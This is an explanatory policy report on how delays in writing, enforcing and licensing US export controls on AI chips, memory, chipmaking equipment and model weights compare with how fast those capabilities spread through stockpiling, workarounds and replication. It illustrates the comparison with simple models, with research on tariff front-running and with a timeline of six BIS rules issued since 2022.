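# How delays in AI and chip controls compare with the spread of the capabilities they target

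## How an AI control moves from decision to enforcement

An export control legally requires exporters to get a government's permission before sending an item, or the technology behind it, to certain countries, organizations or people. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president impose these controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system and keeps a list of controlled items. An exporter who wants to ship one to a restricted destination has to apply for a license. The controls also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a small share of US content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), and separate rules cover some chips that foreign factories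 make with US technology.

Since 2022 the US government has used these powers to limit China's access to AI hardware, and more recently to limit access to AI models. Such controls take time to write, bring into force and enforce. Meanwhile, the capability or the hardware behind it spreads beyond those who first had it, a process called diffusion. Buyers stock up, sellers change their products, and rival developers catch up through their own work. A control that takes effect after this has happened may be legally valid but change very little.

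### What the controls cover

The best-known targets are AI chips. These processors perform many multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in training and running a model. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips, connected in data centers. US rules identify such chips largely by total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which is often used for comparison, scores about 15,800.

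BIS says it is worried that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a broader aim of sustaining US leadership in chips and AI while slowing China's progress. Less smuggling could defeat the narrower aim, because a few thousand chips might be enough for one weapons program, while the US could keep its lead in AI despite the loss of many more.

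A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking layers of memory, joining them with vertical connections and placing the stack close to the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the increase in speed at more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes per second with ordinary memory to 3.35 terabytes per second. Three companies made practically all HBM in 2023: SK Hynix, with 53 percent of the market, Samsung, with 38 percent, and Micron, with 9 percent. Because so few companies sell it, HBM is easier to control than most components.

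Controls target chipmaking equipment because a country that cannot buy chips may try to make them. This equipment includes lithography tools, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. A handful of firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States supply the advanced machines. US controls also cover the components inside these machines and chip design software. Delay probably weakens equipment controls more than chip controls, because every machine delivered before a control takes effect keeps making chips for years.

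A company can also rent computing power over the internet without importing any chips. BIS (2026) gave this as its reason for a November 2026 rule on remote access through data centers in third countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license to supply covered chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (roughly 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

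Finally, a government may want to control the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has adjusted, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. A customer who sends questions to a developer's servers has access to the model but never holds the weights. Restricting access or possession makes sense if the model's abilities are dangerous in themselves, for example in cyberattacks. US policy here is unsettled. BIS created a control-list entry for certain model weights in January 2025 and removed it in the November 2026 rule. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a private letter to restrict foreign access to two models from the developer Anthropic.

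### From evidence to a rule in force

Suppose a US firm sells a data-center chip, the Marlow, that scores just under the legal limit, and officials learn that a Chinese military laboratory is buying it for a supercomputer. BIS gets evidence like this from several sources. GAO reports that for its main chip rules, BIS used information from the National Security Council (the president's security staff), earlier public comments on emerging technology, and advice from Energy Department experts and a standing committee of industry and government representatives. Officials have no deadline for studying the Marlow, so they can take a month or a year.

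The main measure of delay is the implementation lag, the time from when officials decide that a chip needs controlling (the determination) until a control is in legal force and applied in practice. Outsiders rarely see the determination, which may be no more than an agreement at a meeting, so anyone measuring the lag has to rely on what officials later tell auditors or reporters.

According to GAO, Commerce alone drafts the rules. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, reviews the draft and asks the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury to do the same. The process can differ in practice. BIS announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

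For an ordinary federal rule, an agency publishes a proposal, considers public comments, and then publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from this procedure, but the president must notify one committee in each house of Congress before amending the regulations. GAO notes that agencies, which include BIS, must also send a rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it takes effect.

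The exemption lets BIS issue interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has considered public comments. BIS's main stated reason for using them is to prevent stockpiling, which means buying more than current plans require because a restriction is coming. If BIS proposed a Marlow rule and took comments for 60 days, the laboratory would have at least that long to place orders.

Rules that take effect quickly are harder for companies to comply with. Some companies told GAO they had no time to understand the rules before BIS could enforce them, and that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Some stopped exporting until they had worked out what the text meant. A rule can therefore be in force for a while before anyone applies it consistently, and during that time it may block lawful sales and let unlawful ones through.

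BIS files the finished text for public inspection, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, then publishes it. Lead time runs from the first public sign of a control, which may be this filing or a leak or speech months earlier, to the date the control takes effect. The effective date ends the legal lag, the part of the implementation lag that the government controls most directly. Even then, a savings clause may allow Marlows already in transit to be delivered under the old rules.

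### Acting against one company

If the concern is a laboratory more than a chip, BIS can add the laboratory to the Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a license that is usually refused. BIS's regulations require a reasonable belief that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

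Listing requires a vote among agencies but no public notice beforehand. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the decision to an End-User Review Committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a name, but removing or changing an entry takes a unanimous vote. The vote also clears the entry for publication without further review. The determination therefore has a date, but the public learns of it only when BIS publishes the entry. Because a list works by name, a laboratory can buy through an affiliate that nobody has listed yet.

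BIS can act even faster by telling one company, in an is-informed letter, that a specific export now needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a prohibited use. For supercomputers and chipmaking, this power comes from BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS can even give notice orally, with a written version following within two working days. It could write to the Marlow's maker in the morning and stop its sales by the afternoon. A competitor could keep selling a similar chip and might never hear of the letter.

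The committee that runs the Entity List can choose a letter instead of a listing, but BIS can also send one without the committee. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense or Energy, S&P Global (2026) reported. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Unequal application also bears on effectiveness, since a control on one seller does little if the buyer can go to another.

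### The license clock

A license permits a specific export, and the rules set how hard it is to get. For some chips bound for China, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, which some lawyers call an effective ban. It reviews applications for others case by case. If the Marlow's maker applies to sell 5,000 Marlows to a Chinese cloud company, a new waiting period starts when BIS registers the application. BIS's *Part 750* sets a limit in calendar days for each step of the review.

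| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides the application or refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The other agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of the interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 | 58 |
| That committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Commerce Secretary | 5 | 74 |
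| The board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

The steps add up to 90 days, the regulation's overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. This limit comes from a 1995 executive order, which the White House described to Congress at the time, though people often call it statutory. *Administration of export controls*, a section of the U.S. Code, endorses the order's procedures only as a nonbinding "sense of Congress". The next section sets a goal of 30 days for licenses in general.

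Applications can also take longer than the 90-day limit. The clock stops while the applicant answers questions, and it can stop while officials check the buyer abroad or consult another government. If BIS returns a deficient application, a resubmission counts as a new application. An agency that misses its 30-day deadline loses its chance to object, but the exporter doesn't automatically get a license after 90 days. More than half of the exporters who answered a 2026 survey reported an average wait of more than 180 days, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.

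Exporters can keep shipping Marlows while a rule awaits signature, but not while a license application is pending, so a slow licensing office can make a control stricter than its text. Refusals take even longer because the applicant has 20 days to answer a notice that BIS intends to deny the license, and the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice unless BIS decides otherwise. For certain chips, a shorter process lets the exporter notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it needs a license.

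### Violations and penalties

Suppose a buyer in a third country obtains Marlows under a license and secretly resells them to the laboratory. The enforcement lag is the time from a violation to a penalty or another action that stops it. Here it starts on the day of the resale, even if US officials don't know about it.

BIS may learn of a violation through an end-use check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes checks on the buyer before BIS grants a license and verification after the goods have shipped. Companies also report their own possible violations, and officers can seize goods at the port. BIS's special agents then investigate alongside other agencies. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases, and BIS imposes administrative penalties.

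BIS's *Penalties* puts the criminal maximum at 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. The administrative maximum, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 5,000 Marlows sold for $20,000 each, the transaction was worth $100 million and the administrative fine could reach $200 million. BIS can also act before a case ends. Without first hearing the other side, it can issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from US exports for up to 180 days and can be renewed. The order may stop the next shipment, but the laboratory keeps the chips it already has.

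### How capabilities spread, and what a government can undo

A hardware purchase is the simplest kind of diffusion. A Marlow sold before the effective date belongs to its buyer, and BIS has no practical way to recover it from a Chinese data center. The November 2026 rule covers later changes in how a chip is used, even by holders who took no part in the original sale, but it depends on those holders complying or on the US government detecting violations. A control can still block replacements, so the advantage from an early purchase fades over some years as the chips fail and newer ones overtake them.

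A workaround is a legal or illegal route to the controlled capability that the control does not stop. The Marlow's maker might lower the chip's performance until it falls under the new limit. BIS told GAO that companies did this after earlier rules. The laboratory might buy through a foreign subsidiary, pay a smuggler or rent computing abroad. A government can close any of these routes once it knows of them, but the buyer keeps the hardware already delivered. Rented computing is easier to cut off because the provider can end the service, though the customer keeps whatever it has already produced, including any model it has trained.

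In replication, another developer builds a model that matches the first one's capability. It may need only published research, its own experiments and enough chips. A license requirement on the first model does not apply to the second. Chip controls can delay replication because training takes computing power, but once the second model exists, the government that restricted the first cannot withdraw access to it. Cutting off access to the original model helps most against distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, but it only stops the developer from collecting more answers.

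AI capabilities spread fastest through the copying of released weights, which is also the hardest kind of spread to reverse. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and each copy works as well as the original without the developer's servers. The developer can take down the file and a government can forbid further distribution, but neither can delete the copies on other people's disks. Chip controls can still limit use slightly, since users need hardware to run the model, though far less than its developer needed to train it. If the weights have never left the developer's servers, the developer can switch the model off for everyone.

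## A model of delay, stockpiling and replication

Whether a control arrives in time depends on a few quantities. The formulas below for the protected window and the binding date are this report's simplification of how those quantities relate. They ignore politics and prices, but they show which delays matter and roughly how much.

### The protected window

Suppose a new model has a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Let R be the replication lag, the time until another developer's model matches that ability. Let T be the total implementation lag, which here includes the time officials take to notice the ability and decide to control it. Both run from the day the ability first appears. The protected window is the part of R that remains once the control is working:

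protected window = max(0, R − T)

If R is 6.5 months and T is 4 months, the window is 2.5 months, or 38 percent of R. Cutting T by one month would lengthen the window by 40 percent, to 3.5 months. But a government that cuts T from 10 months to 7 still has no window, because the rival's model arrived at 6.5 months.

Slow controls are slightly more promising than this suggests, because officials don't know R in advance. If R is equally likely to be 3 or 10 months and T is 7 months, the window is either zero or 3 months, for an average of 1.5 months. Using the average R of 6.5 months would give no window at all. The government would still be accepting all the drawbacks of the control for an even chance of any benefit.

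R is finite partly because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a number of computing operations, f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices. Algorithms then turn those operations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

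Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep advancing while others reach their earlier level (the performance effect). Both effects come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which analyzed them for training data.

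These ideas give a rough way to calculate R. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. They also report that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, those rates cut the cost of a fixed result by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A rival with half the leader's budget would then match the leader after about 6.5 months, and a rival with a tenth of the budget after about 22 months. The rates are old and the algorithmic one covers only image recognition, so direct tests of current models are a better guide. But the calculation shows that R depends heavily on the rival's budget.

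The model also assumes that rivals learn of better algorithms immediately. Pilz and colleagues doubt this, noting that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy lengthens R, while releasing the weights ends that period at once.

A control can itself change R. Cutting off distillation could lengthen it, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that restrictions also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips, develop algorithms that need less computing and build their own chip industry. If the control in the example led a rival to finish one month sooner, the window would shrink from 2.5 months to 1.5.

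### The binding date

Chips need a different formula because buyers can store them. Suppose a Chinese cloud company normally adds q of the hypothetical Marlow chips each month, and it learns L months in advance that the United States will ban their sale. During this lead time it buys s times its usual number, which leaves it with a surplus of (s − 1)qL chips when the ban starts. If it then draws on the surplus at its normal pace of q a month, the surplus lasts (s − 1)L months. Counting from the announcement:

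binding date = L + (s − 1)L = sL

With q at 1,000, s at 3 and L at 4 months, the company buys 12,000 Marlows before the ban instead of the 4,000 it had planned. The extra 8,000 cover the first 8 months of the ban, so the company first runs short 12 months after the announcement. If it installs the chips as they arrive, it has more computing power during those 12 months than if nobody had proposed a ban. Each extra month of lead time postpones the shortage by three months.

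Together, the two formulas suggest that chip controls are a poor response to an ability that already exists. If a government announced this ban on the day the ability appeared, and R was 6.5 months, the rival would match the ability 5.5 months before running short of chips. The ban could only slow later models.

Real buyers and sellers will not fit these assumptions exactly. Let d be the number of chips a month that the buyer would want after the ban starts, and w the number that still reach it through workarounds. The buyer then draws on its surplus only for the difference:

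binding date = L + (s − 1)qL / (d − w)

| Change to the example | Calculation | Binding date, in months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 8,000/1,000 | 12 |
| The maker can supply only 1.5 times the usual number | 4 + 2,000/1,000 | 6 |
| The buyer's needs double when the ban starts | 4 + 8,000/2,000 | 8 |
| Workarounds bring in 500 chips a month | 4 + 8,000/500 | 20 |
| Needs double and workarounds bring in 500 a month | 4 + 8,000/1,500 | 9.3 |
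| Workarounds bring in 1,000 chips a month | No shortage | Never |

Limited supply may be the most important correction, since a buyer can't stockpile chips that haven't been made. Rising demand also helps the government, because a stock that would have lasted eight months lasts only four if demand doubles.

The aging of stockpiled chips has a similar effect. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes rapid growth in the chips' computing and memory performance. If a successor twice as fast as the Marlow came out on the day the ban started, the company would need 2,000 old chips to match each 1,000 new ones it would have bought, just as if its needs had doubled. Gradual losses matter less. If the stock lost 2.5 percent of its value each month, the surplus would last about 7.3 months instead of 8.

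Leakage delays the date when a control binds because the buyer's stockpile has to replace only the missing part of its supply. *Supply Chain Networks* (2026) models a parallel case in oil, the closure of a strait through which tankers carry much of Asia's crude. Japan loses 84 percent of its supply, so 30 days of stock would last 5.1 weeks. China loses 33 to 37 percent, so by the same arithmetic 30 days of stock would last about 12 weeks. Smuggling and stockpiling reinforce each other in the same way. In the chip example, smuggling 500 chips a month without a stockpile would leave the company short as soon as the ban started. With the stockpile, the same smuggling keeps it fully supplied for another 16 months, and after that it is short by only 500 chips a month.

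### How much buyers stockpile

Most economic research on buying ahead of a restriction concerns tariffs, which make a purchase more expensive without forbidding it. In *Import Stockpiling and Anticipated Tariff Changes*, Riker (2019) shows that storing a good is profitable if its price after the tariff, minus storage and interest costs, is higher than its price today. In his simulation of a 25 percent tariff, with storage and interest costing 5 percent each, buyers store about 15 percent of what they import after the announcement. They store nothing if the tariff is 10 percent or if storage costs 20 percent.

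Buyers in Riker's simulation also store nothing when foreign suppliers can't easily change how much they produce. Those suppliers cut their prices once the tariff starts, so the buyers lose little by waiting. Price cuts can't offset a ban, because the sale is illegal at any price. Scarce supply would limit how many chips a company could stockpile before a ban, but it wouldn't reduce the company's desire to stockpile.

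Studies of actual purchases give some idea of s. Carreras-Valle and Lee (2026), in *Tariff Front-Running*, matched shipping records to the accounts of 5,776 US companies to study the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Imports and inventories started to rise about four quarters before a tariff took effect, roughly when the government opened its investigation and long before anyone announced a rate. Companies also bought more of the same products from countries that the tariffs would not affect. In the paper's model, companies use up their extra stock over three to four quarters. With this one-year lead time, that implies an s of at most about 2, and probably less, since some imports continued after the tariffs.

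Other cases suggest even smaller increases. *Did Importers Try to Front-Run Recent Tariffs on China?* (Cook and Dzholos, 2025) found that US imports of Chinese electric-vehicle batteries rose 15 percent after the government announced new tariffs in May 2024. *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation* (Lam and Bausell, 2007) found that US and Canadian production of heavy trucks rose 20 to 23 percent in the six months before stricter emission standards. If early buying caused that entire increase, the extra trucks would have covered less than a month and a half of normal demand.

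For later truck standards, which took effect in 2007, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimate that dealers' monthly sales were several thousand trucks above normal in the months before the deadline and about as far below normal in the months after it. This is what one would expect if buyers were simply moving their purchases forward. But the consultancy ERM (2022) examined four sets of standards between 2004 and 2014 and found that sales and production data generally did not support the claim that buyers purchased early.

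An s of 3 is therefore high by the standards of these markets. It may still be realistic for chips, because a company that doesn't buy before a ban starts may have no legal way to buy an equivalent chip afterward, whereas a truck buyer who misses the deadline can still buy a more expensive truck. The best way to check is with trade and company records.

Buyers may also stockpile when they think a restriction is unlikely. In the 1990s, the United States decided each year whether to keep its normal tariffs on Chinese goods. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) found that imports rose before each decision and fell after each renewal, although importers apparently saw only a 3.2 percent annual chance that the low tariffs would end. The effect was stronger for goods that were easier to store. An earlier draft (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian,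 2019) explains the pattern with a model in which importers pay a fixed cost per order and wait for delivery, so they already hold some stock and can cheaply bring the next order forward. By this logic, a leaked draft of a chip rule could start stockpiling even if most buyers doubted that the rule would take effect.

Sanctions on Russia had the opposite effect. Using Russian customs records for 2022 and 2023, *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that, for sanctions imposed after April 2022, trade in the targeted products fell many months before the sanctions began. Trade also fell in products that governments might have sanctioned but never did. These products accounted for two-thirds of the roughly $36 billion in imports that Russia lost to the escalation. In the formula, s was below 1, so the restriction was already limiting trade before it became law. Sellers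 may have stopped taking orders to avoid legal trouble. A chipmaker that wants to keep its Chinese customers instead has a reason to ship as much as it can before the deadline. Early warning also helped some Russian buyers, as shipments through friendly countries such as China and Turkey began to rise months before the sanctions.

### Adaptation buffers

The protected window is how long a control keeps others from having an ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments worried about terrorists and criminals should care more about what they do with that time. She calls it an adaptation buffer. It runs from a clear forecast that AI will have a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available, and governments and companies can use it to build defenses.

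Toner's argument depends on distinguishing policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The frontier is the most capable systems at any moment, which need enormous numbers of chips. The cost of a fixed ability keeps falling, so a government that wants to contain it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces of uranium in soil make anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.

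The buffer can be much longer than the protected window because defenders don't have to wait for a control to take effect. Suppose experts can forecast the ability 3 months before it appears, and it becomes widely available when the first rival matches it. With R at 6.5 months, defenders have 9.5 months to prepare, compared with a protected window of 2.5 months. They could have more time if the rival also keeps its model private, or less if someone steals the first model. Toner wants to extend the buffer at both ends, with better forecasts and limited delays to the release of open models.

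*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to organize the defensive work. It traces harm through five stages: the development of a capability, its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Export controls and release restrictions act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, by discouraging harmful use, defending against it or repairing the damage. Against cyberattacks on infrastructure, for example, a government could improve intrusion detection, help operators share information about threats, and pay for backup systems and rapid repair. These measures don't change R or T, but they reduce the harm once the window has closed. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to controls.

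Toner is responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that chips are physical objects governments can track, and that computing power largely determines what a model can do. It cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing used on a model and its benchmark scores. This is a good argument for controlling the most advanced models, but a much weaker one for controlling a fixed capability, since the computing needed for it shrinks each year. Toner agrees that export controls could limit how many developers can build the largest data centers, but considers them useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement.

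Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think restricting access can gain a few months at most, and that a serious attempt to gain more would require limits on open-weight models and even on paid access to private ones. They also worry that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a strategy that relied on such limits. But they acknowledge that governments have so far done little of the defensive work they favor instead. That work takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few AI companies takes only an executive order.

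How long the buffer needs to be depends on how quickly defenders can act. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities and gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes the aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful developers had similar models. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks might have been enough for companies such as Mozilla, which could find and fix flaws in their own software.

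Many other defenders are slower. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems go without available fixes for months or years. Aspen Digital found that the new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. A hospital with old equipment and few technical staff could end a 9.5-month buffer with little changed. It may already be too late for containment in cybersecurity. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean the agencies accept that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

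Biological weapons are the hardest case for Toner's approach. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that vaccines, disease monitoring and stocks of protective equipment take a long time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. They conclude that governments may have to restrict abilities that favor attackers this strongly. Toner accepts that her strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly or if the necessary defenses are too hard to build.

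But a short delay does little for defenses that take years to prepare. If preparing for a new biological threat takes 24 months and R is 6.5 months, the work has to start 17.5 months before the ability appears. If a control added 2.5 months to R, defenders would still have to start 15 months before the ability appears, based on a forecast.

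## How long rules take to come into force

The Marlow example assumed that buyers learn of a ban four months before it starts. Buyers had close to that much warning for six major US rules issued since 2022, but very little of it came from BIS, which usually brought a rule into force within days of releasing the text. Buyers mostly learned of the rules earlier from press reports about what officials were drafting.

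### Dates of six US rules

In the table, "released" means the day the full text became public, which is usually a few days before the Federal Register publishes it.

| Rule | First public sign | Released | Published | In legal force | Transition terms | Suspended or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of October 2022 | Aug. 31, 2022 | Oct. 7, 2022 | Oct. 13, 2022 | In stages, Oct. 7 to 21, 2022 (chips on Oct. 21) | Staggered start | No |
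| Chip rule of October 2023 | June 27, 2023 | Oct. 17, 2023 | Oct. 25, 2023 | Nov. 17, 2023 | One month's notice | No |
| Memory and equipment rule | July 31, 2024 | Dec. 2, 2024 | Dec. 5, 2024 | Dec. 2, 2024 | Until Dec. 31, 2024, for some provisions | No |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Oct. 14, 2024 | Jan. 13, 2025 | Jan. 15, 2025 | Jan. 13, 2025 | Compliance due May 15, 2025, or Jan. 15, 2026, for some parts | Not enforced from May 13, 2025; removed Nov. 19, 2026 |
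| Affiliates Rule | May 30, 2025 | Sept. 29, 2025 | Sept. 30, 2025 | Sept. 29, 2025 | Until Nov. 28, 2025, for some transactions | Suspended Nov. 10, 2025, to Jan. 10, 2027 |
| Remote-access rule | No clear date | Nov. 16, 2026 | Nov. 19, 2026 | Nov. 19, 2026 | 90 days for existing data centers, 30 days for shipments under way | No |

The October 2022 rule set the first broad limits on selling advanced chips to China, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. Allied governments set their own dates for equipment controls, so these dates apply only to US controls.

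The dates in the "first public sign" column are the least certain. For the 2022 rule, the sign is Nvidia's disclosure to investors that the government had ordered it, five days earlier, to get a license before selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. For the next four rules, it is a press report, from the Wall Street Journal in 2023 and from Bloomberg after that. Some of these reports described the coming rule only loosely. In October 2024, for example, Bloomberg wrote about caps on sales to certain countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule covered the whole world. Buyers with good contacts in Washington may also have known about the rules before these reports.

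The remote-access rule has no usable starting date because people had expected something like it for so long. The Information was already describing it as long-awaited before the release, in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

| Rule | First sign to legal force (lead time), in days | Release to legal force, in days | Publication to legal force, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
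| Chip rule of October 2022 (chip provisions) | 51 | 14 | 8 |
| Chip rule of October 2023 | 143 | 31 | 23 |
| Memory and equipment rule | 124 | 0 | −3 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 91 | 0 | −2 |
| Affiliates Rule | 122 | 0 | −1 |
| Remote-access rule | Unknown | 3 | 0 |
| **Range** | 51 to 143 | 0 to 31 | −3 to 23 |
| **Median** | 122 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The median lead time of 122 days is almost exactly the four months in the Marlow example. If buyers tripled their purchases during that time, as the hypothetical cloud company did, they would start to run short about a year after the first press report.

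Six cases are too few to support much more than that. They are also the best-known rules from an agency that issues many smaller ones, not a random sample. Because the table includes only published rules, it leaves out every rule that officials drafted and then abandoned. For example, BIS sent the White House a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" on February 26, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026) and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

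The table also can't show the full legal lag, but the 2022 rule gives a minimum estimate. The government had decided to restrict the A100 and H100 by August 26, when it wrote to Nvidia, and the general chip controls began 56 days later. Officials had presumably been discussing the decision for some time before sending the letter.

### Why the dates need separate measurement

The publication date, though the easiest to look up, is a poor guide to when a rule takes effect. Three of the six rules took effect before the Federal Register published them. This is possible because, under federal law, filing a document for public inspection gives legal notice of it. BIS's *Public Briefing on Changes to Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) confirms that the memory and equipment rule went on public display on December 2, the day it took effect. The Federal Register published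 it three days later.

A rule can also take effect on different dates in different places. The October 2022 controls did not originally cover Macau, and BIS extended them there on January 17, 2023, 88 days after the chip controls began for the rest of China. In the meantime, a seller could have needed a license to ship to a nearby mainland city but not to Macau.

A control can take effect earlier for one company than for others. The October 2023 rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirements for its main data-center chips applied immediately. Nvidia sold most of the affected chips, so its date probably matters more than the official one. Using Nvidia's date would shorten the gap between the rule's release and its legal force from 31 days to 6, and the lead time from 143 days to 118.

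Even after a rule is in force, companies may not apply it straight away. The government shut down before anyone could add the Affiliates Rule to the online code of federal regulations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025). A compliance officer who checked the code that October would have found the old text, even though the new rule was legally binding.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

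The AI Diffusion Rule is the clearest example of a control that came into force but was never applied. BIS released it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with terms that varied by destination, and the first US export controls on the weights of certain closed models.

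The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, according to GAO, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. BIS delayed some provisions longer, until 365 days after publication. Such delays can be reasonable, since companies and foreign governments had much new work to do under the rule. But the delay to May also gave a new administration four months to reconsider the rule before it affected any shipments.

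On May 13, two days before compliance was due, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) includes a later note on the decision. The press release did not remove the rule from the regulations. BIS formally removed it 555 days later, as part of the November 2026 remote-access rule, but kept a few pieces, including a license exception for chip manufacturing.

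The law firm Pillsbury describes companies making "risk-based decisions" about compliance during this period. An exporter that ignored the rule was relying on officials not to change their minds. It was also unclear whether the press release itself counted as a rule that should have gone to Congress, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide.

Before 2025, sellers needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to an office or data center outside China. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the passages containing this requirement. Once BIS stopped enforcing the new text, exporters could argue about whether the old requirement still applied.

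BIS took more than a year to answer. In guidance dated May 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), it told exporters to "continue to seek" licenses for these sales, which implies that the duty had never lapsed. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* instead described an opening that the May 2025 decision had created, and reported that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. The guidance let existing data centers keep using their chips, so any that had already arrived stayed in service.

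BIS may well have the better reading of the law, but a duty that sellers doubt for 383 days is unlikely to stop as many chips as one they understand. Canceling the AI Diffusion Rule also weakened an older control that the government still wanted, and a study that counted the rule only as a canceled control would miss this side effect.

### The Affiliates Rule

Companies had to comply with the Affiliates Rule for only six weeks. It targeted listed companies that buy through unlisted subsidiaries. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed entities. BIS no longer had to find and name each subsidiary, but sellers had to investigate who owned their customers.

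BIS issued the rule on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the same day. On November 1, after trade talks with China, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) made the suspension effective on November 10, so the rule was in force for 42 days. Exporters still had to comply during the nine days between the announcement and the suspension.

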